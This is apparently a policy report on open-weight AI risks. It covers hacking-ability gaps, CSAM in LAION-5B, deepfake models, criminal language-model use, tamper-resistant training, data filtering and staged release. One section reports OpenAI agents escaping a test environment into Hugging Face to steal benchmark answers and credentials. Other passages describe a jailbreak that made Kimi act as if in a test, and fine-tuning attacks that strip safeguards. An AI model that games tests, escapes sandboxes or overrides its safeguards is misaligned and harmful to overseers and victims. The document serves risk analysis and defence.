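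*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in general ability between open and closed models by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the gap grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, and none had. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

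| Estimate | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

The estimates come from different tests, so the small changes between them don't establish a trend. Open models do seem further behind in hacking than in general ability. All of these figures compare released models, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. The gap may now widen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an estimated gap of nine months for Chinese models if American companies stop rivals from training on their models' output. Tighter chip controls are also slowing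 Chinese developers.

In July, Kimi K3 did less well at hacking than on popular benchmarks. UK AISI and CAISI tested how well it could turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. It scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at such work. K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code it chose, in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models achieved it in 20 on average.

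The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route in, so this is evidence of a threat only to small, poorly defended organisations. One success in ten is also more worrying when an attacker can run the model privately as often as they like. UK AISI estimated that a full run with GLM-5.2 costs about $46, roughly half as much as with a comparable closed model.

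Open models improved again within weeks. When Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on the same set of Chrome flaws, it produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts. Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from April, produced 56. The institutes may have used a different set-up to test K3, but the increase from none for K3 to 50 for GLM-5.3 is too large to dismiss.

OpenAI's 2025 verdict is therefore weak evidence about the open models of late 2026. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. The marginal test also becomes easier to pass as open models become more dangerous, because the next developer can compare its model with GLM-5.3, which anyone can already download, and correctly report that the release would add little risk.

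## Cases in which openness did not prevent harm

People have already caused harm with models whose weights anyone could download and examine. Offenders use open image models to make sexual images of children, other people have published thousands of models for making fake pictures of real women, and hackers have used an open language model in an attack.

### LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion

In March 2022 the German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of 5.8 billion links to web images, each paired with a short text. Developers use such pairs to train image generators. LAION argued at the time that open data would allow "transparent investigation" of dangers that might otherwise go unnoticed, and warned that nobody had curated the links. In October 2022 the American company Runway released Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image generator trained on data from LAION-5B.

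The investigation that LAION had hoped for came in December 2023, when *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that the dataset contained child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Most American institutions, including Thiel's at Stanford, may not lawfully look at such images, according to a report reprinted by the AI Incident Database, so the team compared fingerprints of the pictures with fingerprints of known abuse images. One tool, PhotoDNA, computes fingerprints that still match after a picture is resized or compressed. The team also searched for pictures similar to the known ones and asked outside organisations to check the new candidates. The team found 3,226 suspected items, of which outsiders had confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*.

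Thiel could find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B only because the dataset was public. Companies that train on private collections of web pictures may have the same problem, and no outsider could find it. Still, almost 21 months passed after LAION-5B's release before anyone reported the problem, although LAION's leaders had written in public chats in 2021 that such images might get into their datasets. Few people could have searched thoroughly, because child-protection organisations do not publish their lists of digital fingerprints of known abuse images.

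LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the findings from the press a day before the report came out, and says it should have had time to act first, as software maintainers usually do. It then obtained 16.2 million fingerprints from two child-protection organisations and more from Thiel, removed 2,236 matching links, and published a cleaned version on 30 August 2024. LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead. The limit covers only images already on record, since fingerprints cannot match unrecorded ones. LAION also removed about 65 million other entries that its filters rated very likely to be explicit.

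Software developers normally publish the exact lines they change to fix a problem. LAION could not publish the list of bad links because it would have directed people to illegal images. Instead, it hid those links among millions of other deletions, so anyone with the old dataset can remove them by comparing the two versions and deleting every link that is missing from the new one. LAION urged people to do this but could not make them.

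Cleaning the dataset also did not change Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose weights had been public for 14 months when Thiel's report appeared. Thorn, an American child-safety non-profit, and Stanford researchers had already reported in June 2023 that offenders were using the model to produce abuse images, according to Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024). Versions that people had trained further on adult pornography were still the most popular tool in offenders' dark-web communities in late 2024.

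Runway removed the model from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes the company calling this a "planned deprecation" of work it no longer maintained. Until then, people could download the model there freely, and did so more than 6 million times in one month, according to IEEE Spectrum. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that it still had over 3 million monthly downloads on the same site around January 2025. The model clearly remained available after Runway removed the original, though automated systems may download a model many times and most users presumably have lawful purposes.

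A clean dataset might not have prevented the misuse. Thiel wrote in the report that the illegal images probably had some influence on the model, but that a model can also combine what it has learned separately about children and about sex. LAION could repair the dataset, but the misuse depended on a general ability to combine concepts, which also makes image generators useful.

### Counting synthetic abuse images

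The Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026) reports that the British charity, which finds abuse images online and has them removed, found more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) puts the half-year total at 6,310, compared with just over 4,500 for the previous year. These figures exclude videos, of which the foundation found 3,443 in 2025 and 13 in 2024.

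The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that AI-generated images made up only about 1% of the abuse images the foundation acted on in 2025. But these images also harm real people, because offenders train models on pictures of known victims, some of them now adults, and produce new images of their abuse.

The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* acknowledges that the foundation's counts depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. A change in how analysts search could explain part of a 40% rise, but hardly a 260-fold increase in videos. Much of the material goes undetected because offenders make it on their own computers and share it over encrypted networks.

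The evidence on open models comes mainly from watching offenders' forums. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open-source systems offenders' "tool of choice" because they run offline without moderation and people can train them further. Some dark-web forums ban members who use cloud services for this purpose, for fear that the company could trace them. The foundation thinks several open video models released in 2025 may have contributed to that year's jump. It cannot easily establish what share of the images came from open models, because people can remove the details in a file that would identify the software.

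### Models made to depict real people

Hawkins and colleagues at Oxford looked for altered models rather than the images people make with them. Many of these models are LoRAs, small add-on files that adjust a larger model, here so that it draws a particular person. Making one can take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a good home computer.

The researchers first collected every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. They found 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and December 2024. Some depicted little-known people, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. One user uploaded 975 of the models, and about half of the 2,804 uploaders shared only one.

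The researchers labelled by hand 15,349 variants of two open model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, using the variants' names and descriptions on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 depicted real people, and 96% of these depicted women. Variants depicting real people made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the Flux ones. None of the descriptions the researchers examined mentioned the person's consent.

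The study doesn't show how many fake images people made. One download can lead to thousands of pictures or none, and for ethical reasons the researchers did not run the models. It is also hard to tell how many uploaders intended their models for sexual images. They tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude". Civitai's rules banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid explicit tags, so the share of models meant for sexual images could be much higher than the tags suggest.

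Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* easily found models on Hugging Face for making pornographic images of female celebrities. The models violated the site's own policy and could be found without examining any weights, since they had explicit file names and most carried the celebrity's name.

Removing the models was harder than finding them. When Civitai announced in May 2025 that it would ban models of real people, it gave uploaders a short time before it deleted them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that this warning prompted users to organise on the chat service Discord, save the models and upload them again elsewhere.

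### Criminal use of open language models

Claims about criminal use rest on very different evidence for image models and language models. Investigators can find the pictures an image model produced, but criminal use of a language model may leave only a well-written fraudulent email, which a person or any of many models could have written.

The clearest evidence comes from real attacks in which the model's name appears in the attacker's software. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described a malicious program called LAMEHUG that hackers had emailed to government officials. It sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight Chinese model, and received commands for collecting information and documents from the victim's computer. The Ukrainian team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state group, so this was probably espionage rather than ordinary crime. The hackers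 used a copy of the model hosted through Hugging Face instead of running it themselves, so a company could have cut off their access.

Criminals also advertise language models for sale. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites work by the security researcher Vitaly Simonovich as evidence that people have adapted open-weight models for malicious tasks. Simonovich examined two chatbots that sellers offered under the name WormGPT in 2024 and 2025. One appeared to run on Mixtral, the open-weight model that Mistral released over BitTorrent. The other was xAI's closed model Grok with instructions to ignore its safeguards. An advertisement does not show that the product works or that anyone has used it to harm a victim.

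Laboratory demonstrations show that open models can be used for harm. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had discovered ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, that used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to write its attack code. The ransomware was a prototype built by researchers at New York University. In September 2026 Mindgard interfered with the written instructions of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to make it respond as if it were in a test environment, and the model then explained how to make bombs and chemical weapons. CBS News reports that the process took a week. Mindgard did not change the model's weights, and people get past the safeguards of closed models in similar ways. But Moonshot cannot see or stop someone who does this to Kimi on their own computer.

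Internet surveys give some idea of how many people run open models themselves. In January 2026, researchers at the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 computers in 130 countries on which strangers could reach Ollama, a popular program for running such models. The researchers could read the operator's instructions to about a quarter of the models they observed. They judged that 7.5% of those instructions, or about 2% of all the models they observed, could enable harmful activity, but this doesn't show that anyone committed a crime. The survey probably missed the most serious criminals, who have good reason not to leave their computers open to strangers.

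### The attack on Hugging Face

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, closed models caused the harm and an open model helped with the defence. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, which measures how well AI agents can turn software flaws into working attacks. According to Willison (2026), a model broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face to steal the answers. Fortune (2026) reports that the attack lasted from 9 to 13 July and involved about 17,600 actions, most of which achieved nothing.

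Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents submitted a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the site's data processing, which let them run their own code on one of its machines. From there they collected passwords and other credentials and moved into several internal systems over a weekend. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to contain test problems and solutions. They also read some technical records of search queries.

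Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models, detected the attack. To reconstruct it, staff needed a model to read more than 17,000 log entries full of real attack commands. These commands triggered the closed models' safeguards, so staff ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours instead of the usual days. They did not yet know whose models had attacked them. OpenAI did not announce until 21 July that the attackers were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*).

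Willison considers this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models weakens defenders. Hugging Face concluded, more modestly, that companies should have a capable model ready to run themselves before an attack. It added that the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Providers could solve part of the problem by giving verified defenders fewer restrictions, but defenders would still have to send their logs, including stolen credentials, to an outside company. Running GLM-5.2 locally kept that data in-house.

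The incident is good evidence that open access is valuable, but not that inspection is. Local control would have helped keep the credentials safe even if GLM-5.2 had contained a backdoor, although the backdoor could still have distorted the analysis. The repair was quick because Hugging Face ran the affected servers and could close the two weaknesses everywhere at once, which was unrelated to open weights.

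### Would the harm have happened anyway?

A harm that involves an open model might have happened without the model's release. Suppose that 1,000 people misuse a new open model. If the developer had kept it closed, 700 of them would have used an older open model, 200 would have used a closed service or photo-editing software, and 100 would have given up. The release then accounts for misuse by 100 people, plus any extra damage the other 900 did because the new model was better. The total is higher if the comparison is with a world without any open models, because the 700 would also have needed another method, and some of them would have given up or been caught.

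Offenders' behaviour suggests that openness matters for synthetic abuse images. Some ban cloud services from their forums because companies might trace them, so they would presumably produce less, or get caught more often, if they had only those services. Hawkins and colleagues also note that filters often make non-consensual images harder to create with closed models. But people made such images with Photoshop long before AI image generators existed, and the Internet Watch Foundation criticises some companies for launching these generators without adequate safeguards. Open models have probably increased the harm substantially, though nobody has measured by how much.

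The case is weaker for language models, since criminals can also get help from closed ones, as the Grok-based WormGPT shows. Comparing the number of known incidents would make closed models look worse relative to open ones than they are, because nobody has records of how people use copies of an open model on private computers. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It could ban and report the accounts because it runs the model and can see how people use it.

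Prevented harm is even harder to see, and many of openness's successes go unrecorded, so known failures cannot show how often it fails. The Blaze's *Child sexual abuse material found in AI training dataset* reports that Google did not make an image model public after an audit found inappropriate content. Any abuse that audit prevented cannot be counted. Civitai told Thorn's safety programme that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making child abuse images, but no one knows how many of those uploaders gave up rather than going elsewhere. LAION's cleaned dataset may also have kept illegal images out of later models. The xz backdoor is unusual because Freund's discovery became public before most systems had installed the compromised release.

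For these cases, the four questions have the following answers:

| Case | Visible in what was published? | Did anyone find it? | Could anyone fix it? | Did the fix reach every copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal images in LAION-5B (flaw) | Yes, to people with fingerprint lists | Yes, after almost 21 months | Yes, for images already on record | No, holders of old copies had to act themselves |
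| Abuse images made with Stable Diffusion 1.5 (misuse) | Partly, by running the model | Yes, by June 2023 | Not by cleaning the dataset | No, downloads continued after Runway removed it |
| Models of real people (misuse) | Yes, usually from the name | Yes | Sites could delete them | No, users saved and re-uploaded them |
| Criminal use of language models (misuse) | No, it depends on the user | Sometimes, from malicious software or exposed computers | A host can block users of its own copy | No, private copies are out of reach |
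| Weaknesses behind the Hugging Face attack (flaw) | Not in any model's weights | Yes, within days, from monitoring | Yes | Yes, Hugging Face ran the servers |

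## Building limits into the weights before release

A worst-case test measures how harmful other people could make a model. Some researchers are trying to reduce that potential harm by changing the weights before anyone downloads them. A filter or trained refusal leaves the ability in the model, so an attacker only has to remove the safeguard. If a model never learned how to pick locks, an attacker who downloaded it would still have to train it to do so.

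Researchers usually measure the strength of such a limit by how many steps of fine-tuning it takes to remove it. In each step, the computer processes a small batch of examples and slightly adjusts the weights. A limit that lasts 50 steps is barely an obstacle, while one that lasted as long as the original training would leave an attacker no better off than someone training a model from scratch.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

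In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing text about dangerous biology from a language model's training data keeps the model from learning that subject. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens apiece. One model learned from unfiltered data, and the others from versions with less and less text about that subject.

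Nobody can read that much text, so the researchers needed an automated filter that used little computing. In the first stage, a simple program searched every document for terms such as "pathogen", using a list that another AI model had compiled from 24,453 documents on risky topics. About 92% of the documents passed because they contained fewer than two of these terms. In the second stage, a small language model trained on labelled examples assessed the rest and rejected those that seemed to concern dangerous biology. The whole process used 0.83% as much computing as training the main model. For the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed everything the first had flagged, including many harmless documents.

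The researchers tested the models on knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The standard multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%. In a harder version, where the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the most strictly filtered one scored 24%, about the same as guessing. With filtering, the average score on four tests of general ability fell only slightly, from 56.1% to 55.5%.

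The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of text about risky biology. The filtered models resisted after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training did. Even fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly undid those safeguards, but it did not restore the missing biology knowledge in the filtered models.

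Filtering failed when the prompt contained the missing information. The researchers had another AI model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the summary with the question. An AI agent that can search the web might therefore make up for much of what its training left out. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could find the documents without the model's help. That is true of a single fact, but a novice may not know what to search for or how to combine the results. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that human experts search better in their own field than novices do, and that nobody has tested whether the same is true of large models.

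The researchers could block this route by adding circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal activity on chosen topics. Models with both protections failed the questions even when given the answer. But no combination of protections withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers also trained models on false biology to teach them misinformation, but this often raised their scores.

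This is the best evidence so far for a limit that stays in the weights, but the models were weaker than other open models of their size, had no training in conversation and only answered test questions. The researchers also acknowledge that a different attack might have worked better than theirs.

### Knowledge and behaviour

Other attempts at filtering have worked less well. OpenAI's milder filtering of biology data made little difference to gpt-oss. O'Brien and colleagues also examined another team's models, whose training data had been filtered to reduce toxic and otherwise harmful text. These models were not consistently harder to fine-tune for harmful purposes than unfiltered ones, and a few examples in a prompt were enough to make them misbehave.

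O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from what the filter is meant to prevent. A precise scientific fact appears in a small share of documents, and a model that has read none of them cannot easily work it out. But a model can learn to insult people or obey harmful requests from text that no filter would remove, because insults need only ordinary words and obeying a harmful request takes the same skill as obeying a harmless one. Removing examples of harmful behaviour may even make a model worse at recognising and refusing it.

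This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because gpt-oss's filter was also aimed at knowledge. That filter may have left too much biology in. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes that the results seem to depend on how developers filter the data. It adds that developers often don't document how much data they removed, which makes comparison difficult. It also reports that filtering whole fields of science has worked better than filtering narrow topics within them.

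Hacking is harder to limit this way than biology, because removing what attackers need would also make the model worse at finding and repairing security flaws. A model might also combine harmless parts into a dangerous ability, as Thiel suspected Stable Diffusion had done.

Filtering also conflicts with full openness about training data. Someone who wants to undo the filtering needs the documents that the developer removed, so publishing a list of them would show that person what to look for. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and filtering code but withheld the dataset of filtered text as a precaution. LAION similarly could not publish its list of illegal images.

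### Unlearning, and training against an attacker

Once a model is trained, filtering no longer helps, but developers can still use "unlearning" methods, which train the model further to make it worse at a chosen subject. These methods usually suppress the knowledge without removing it. Attackers can reverse them by fine-tuning the model on fewer than 100 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

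Developers of tamper-resistant training try to prepare a model for this attack. Let `w` be the weights that the developer publishes, and `R(w, k)` all the versions an attacker could produce from them in at most `k` steps of fine-tuning. `H` is a model's performance on a harmful task and `U` its performance on useful ones. The developer wants to solve this problem:

```
choose w to minimise:   the highest H(v) among all v in R(w, k)
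while keeping:          U(w) at or above some level u
```

Under the first line, the model must do badly at the harmful task even after the attacker's best `k` steps. Without the second line, the developer could replace all the weights with random numbers, which would resist fine-tuning very well but make the model useless. Increasing `k` adds versions to `R(w, k)` and removes none, so the highest `H` can only stay the same or rise. If `k` is large enough, the attacker can train the ability from scratch, whatever `w` the developer chooses.

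Nobody can try every possible attack, so researchers use a sample. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced one of the best-known methods, TAR, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They began with a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and applied an ordinary unlearning method. They then simulated an attacker by fine-tuning the model on dangerous material for 64 steps, measured how far the attack had succeeded, and adjusted the pre-attack weights to make it less successful. The adjustment also kept the model's behaviour on ordinary text close to what it had been. They repeated this cycle of attack and adjustment 750 times.

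At first, the model learned to resist only the attacker's opening steps. The researchers got better results when they trained the model to be as uncertain as possible about the next word in dangerous text, instead of training it to make the simulated attacker's predictions as wrong as possible.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows the percentage of questions models answered correctly on their biosecurity test, where guessing would score 25%. RMU is an earlier unlearning method.

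| Model | General knowledge | Biosecurity before attack | Biosecurity after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

Before an attack, RMU and TAR appear to remove knowledge almost equally well. Fine-tuning restored most of the lost knowledge to the RMU model but little to the TAR model. However, TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by 12.6 points, a large loss for a developer that wants people to use its model. TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% without it.

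The last column is an average, but the developer has to worry about the attacker's best attempt, because one success is enough even after 25 failures. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR was less effective against some kinds of fine-tuning that were not used in its training, and thought that later work could close these gaps.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) carried out several independent case studies of safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning, and cautioned against relying too much on such methods in their current state. O'Brien and colleagues, summarising this work and another team's tests, write that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. They left it out of their own comparison partly for these reasons. According to *Open Technical Problems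 in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, developers often report that such defences withstand thousands of steps or more, but outside testers have confirmed several hundred at most.

The largest comparison, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), tried nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, some with special defences, and searched for the most effective settings for each. It counted an attack only if the model kept most of its general ability, because a model that agrees to everything but has lost its skills is not much use to a criminal. It found at least one effective attack on every model. TAR lowered the worst result slightly, but the TAR model had lost more than half its score on a general knowledge test before anyone attacked it.

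Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models. None withstood the strongest attacks while keeping the model useful. Tuning two of the defences against a much weaker attack improved the results in several cases, so these methods may protect a model from careless or accidental changes. The study measured whether models complied with harmful requests, not whether they retained harmful information. It is therefore strong evidence against claims of durable refusals, but weaker evidence about TAR's biosecurity scores. The study also did not test filtering.

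### Keeping risky knowledge in removable parts

Filtering gives a developer one model with one fixed set of abilities. A company that wanted to sell virology help to vetted laboratories and also publish a model without it would have to train two. Research by Anthropic and the software firm AE Studio aims to produce both versions from one training run. In his July 2026 reply to the open letter, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, cited this research as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

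*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GRAM, which adds small groups of neurons, or modules, to every layer of a model, one for each risky subject. When the model trains on text about virology, it uses both its general neurons and the virology modules to predict the next word. In the simplest version, described in Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, only the virology modules learn from that text. The knowledge collects there, and the developer can later delete it.

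The separation was less strict in the main experiment, where the general weights also learned from about half of the risky text. This lets a model learn the subject better but spreads some of the knowledge outside the modules. The model had 800 million weights and trained on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. A developer could make 16 versions of the model by keeping or deleting the modules for each subject.

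Roland and colleagues scored each version against an ordinary model trained on all the data. A score of 1 on a subject means the two predict text about it equally well. A score of 0.6 means the version does as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, deleting the modules for one topic reduced the score on that topic to 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model trained without that topic. The score on a topic whose modules they kept was 0.99.

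"Removed" therefore means that the model has about as little knowledge of a subject as a filtered model, which can still learn a good deal about it from general text. The same was true of the four realistic subjects, and GRAM resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. An unlearning method in the same test lost most of its effect. But the attackers had only about half a million tokens for each subject, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data could recover some of the knowledge, as with filtered models.

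GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers removed the labels from half the training data. After they deleted the modules, the average score on the unwanted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for models trained on filtered data. A filter misses unlabelled virology papers, so the whole model learns from them. With GRAM, the virology modules seem to absorb much of what these papers teach, because they already specialise in the subject. This could matter in practice, since no developer can label trillions of tokens without mistakes.

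The researchers repeated the main test at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Deleting modules set larger models back further relative to ordinary models of the same size, and fine-tuning recovered less. That is encouraging, but Roland and colleagues note that in absolute terms the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. A large model with its virology modules deleted could be better at virology than a small model with nothing removed.

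Nobody has yet tested GRAM on a leading model, or on one that has gone through the usual training for conversation. The study measured how well models predict text, not whether they can help someone carry out a dangerous task. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. Some risky knowledge may be too entangled with useful knowledge for any method to separate.

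A developer that wanted only an open model could get much the same protection by filtering its training data. With modules, a developer could also keep the complete model on its own servers for approved customers and publish a copy with the modules deleted. This would remove a commercial reason not to filter. A simpler approach could do the same, and it performed about as well in the main tests. The researchers trained one model on filtered data and put the risky knowledge into small add-on files, which a developer could keep private.

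### What it costs to undo a limit

How much such a limit is worth depends partly on what an attacker would have to pay to undo it, compared with training the ability from nothing. The cost of undoing it has two main parts:

```
cost of undoing = number of steps × price per step + cost of the examples
```

O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two chips. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, it cost about $100, or one cent per step. The original training used about 1,800 times as many tokens, so at the same price per token it would have cost about $180,000. Suppose that a large model costs $100 million to train on 20 trillion tokens, and that collecting suitable examples costs $50,000 for either model. All these prices are illustrative.

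| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Training from nothing | $180,000 | $100 million |
| 500 steps of fine-tuning | $5 | $75 |
| 10,000 steps of fine-tuning | $100 | $1,500 |
| Collecting the examples | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 10,000 steps plus examples | $50,100 | $51,500 |
| Share of the cost of training | 28% | 0.05% |

Raising the small model's resistance from 500 steps to 10,000 costs the attacker only $95 more in this case, because nearly all of the cost comes from the examples. O'Brien and colleagues also expect good data to be the main obstacle. They note that the research dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and that genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. An attacker who already has the data, or can find it online, would face almost no obstacle.

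The large model in the table is more worrying because undoing its limit costs about the same as for the small model but gives the attacker a far more valuable model. The comparison assumes that both models lose their limits after 10,000 steps, which nobody has shown. Larger models might need more steps, as the GRAM experiments suggest, or fewer if they learn faster from each example.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* argues that anyone with enough data and fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make harmful changes "sufficiently onerous". The paper expresses doubt that requiring even thousands of fine-tuning steps is much of a barrier, since they may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Such a requirement would still stop some people, including those who lack the data or skill, or who would give up at the first difficulty.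 It would be less effective against a well-funded group, which could also republish the altered model.

Few developers have reported trying to build limits into a model's weights before release. The review examined the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open model families of 2025. It found mentions of selecting training data for safety in six, some only a sentence or two long, and no mention of tamper-resistant training in any. Developers may have done more than they documented, but users have little to check.

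Users cannot confirm from the weights alone that a developer filtered its training data. Cryptographers have designed ways for a developer to prove what it left out without revealing the rest of the data, but for models with billions of weights these proofs would take an impractical amount of computing. An outsider with the weights can instead fine-tune the model on the subject the developer says it filtered out and measure how quickly it learns. If the model picks up the subject within a few dozen training steps, the weights probably already contained that knowledge.

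## Controlling who gets a copy: staged release, licences and hosting sites

An attacker can't fine-tune a limit out of a model without first getting the weights. A developer can therefore also reduce harm by choosing who gets a copy and when, and the sites that distribute models can refuse to carry some of them. Before release, a developer can choose from a range of options:

| Choice | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do afterwards |
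|---|---|---|
| Full publication | The weights, for anyone | Publish a new version, ask sites to remove copies |
| Staged release | Smaller versions first, the full weights later | Stop before the next stage |
| Approved downloads | The weights, for vetted researchers | Refuse new applicants, sue anyone who breaks the agreement |
| Supervised access | Use of the model on the developer's machines | Watch, limit or end anyone's access |

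### GPT-2 and LLaMA

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI then published a larger version in May, another in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. In the meantime it let four research institutions study the larger versions under a legal agreement, through a secure interface for generating text, or both. Cornell University, for example, studied how easily disinformation written by the model fools people.

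OpenAI also watched online forums and found people discussing misuse but only a few explicit plans, and the people involved seemed to know little about the technology. This was reassuring about spammers, but it could not rule out use by governments, which are much harder to observe. For the first three months, outsiders had only the smallest version, so the lack of misuse was weak evidence about the largest.

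Students at two universities built their own versions of the model before OpenAI had finished releasing it. One student, in Munich, decided not to publish after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that this was feasible. By November OpenAI had concluded that secrecy would no longer work, because motivated people could reproduce the full model from what it had already released and described. Staged release had gained some time for research, but how much depended on what other people did, and OpenAI largely could not find out how far they had got.

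When Meta announced its LLaMA models in February 2023, researchers had to apply for the weights, and Meta would approve access case by case for non-commercial research only, according to its *Introducing LLaMA* (2023). About a week later, someone posted a link to the full set of files on the message board 4chan. Users put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests, as *Runaway LLaMA* recounts, but the files were also circulating over BitTorrent. Two US senators wrote to Meta that its vetting appeared "to have been minimal", according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023).

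Better vetting might have delayed the leak, but to prevent one it would have had to work for every applicant. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of a leak is about 10% with ten recipients and 63% with 100. Solaiman and colleagues had noted this trade-off between the number of partners and the risk of a leak.

After the leak, the restrictions mainly affected people who obeyed them. Stanford researchers held back the weights of a model they had built on LLaMA while they talked to Meta about releasing them. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution said in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all", because it was still relatively closed to the public but available to any malicious person who looked for it.

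### Inspection without a copy

With supervised access, the weights stay on the developer's machines. In the simplest form, researchers can only send prompts and read the answers. A sandbox, which is a restricted environment for running programs, lets them do more. For example, they could upload a program that records the model's activations or fine-tunes a temporary copy, and take away only the results. Most of the searches for backdoors and worst-case tests described earlier could in principle be done this way. The developer would have to check what leaves the sandbox, since a dishonest researcher could try to smuggle out the weights in pieces. The weights could still leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stable Diffusion's weights leaked 12 days after its developer began offering a hosted version.

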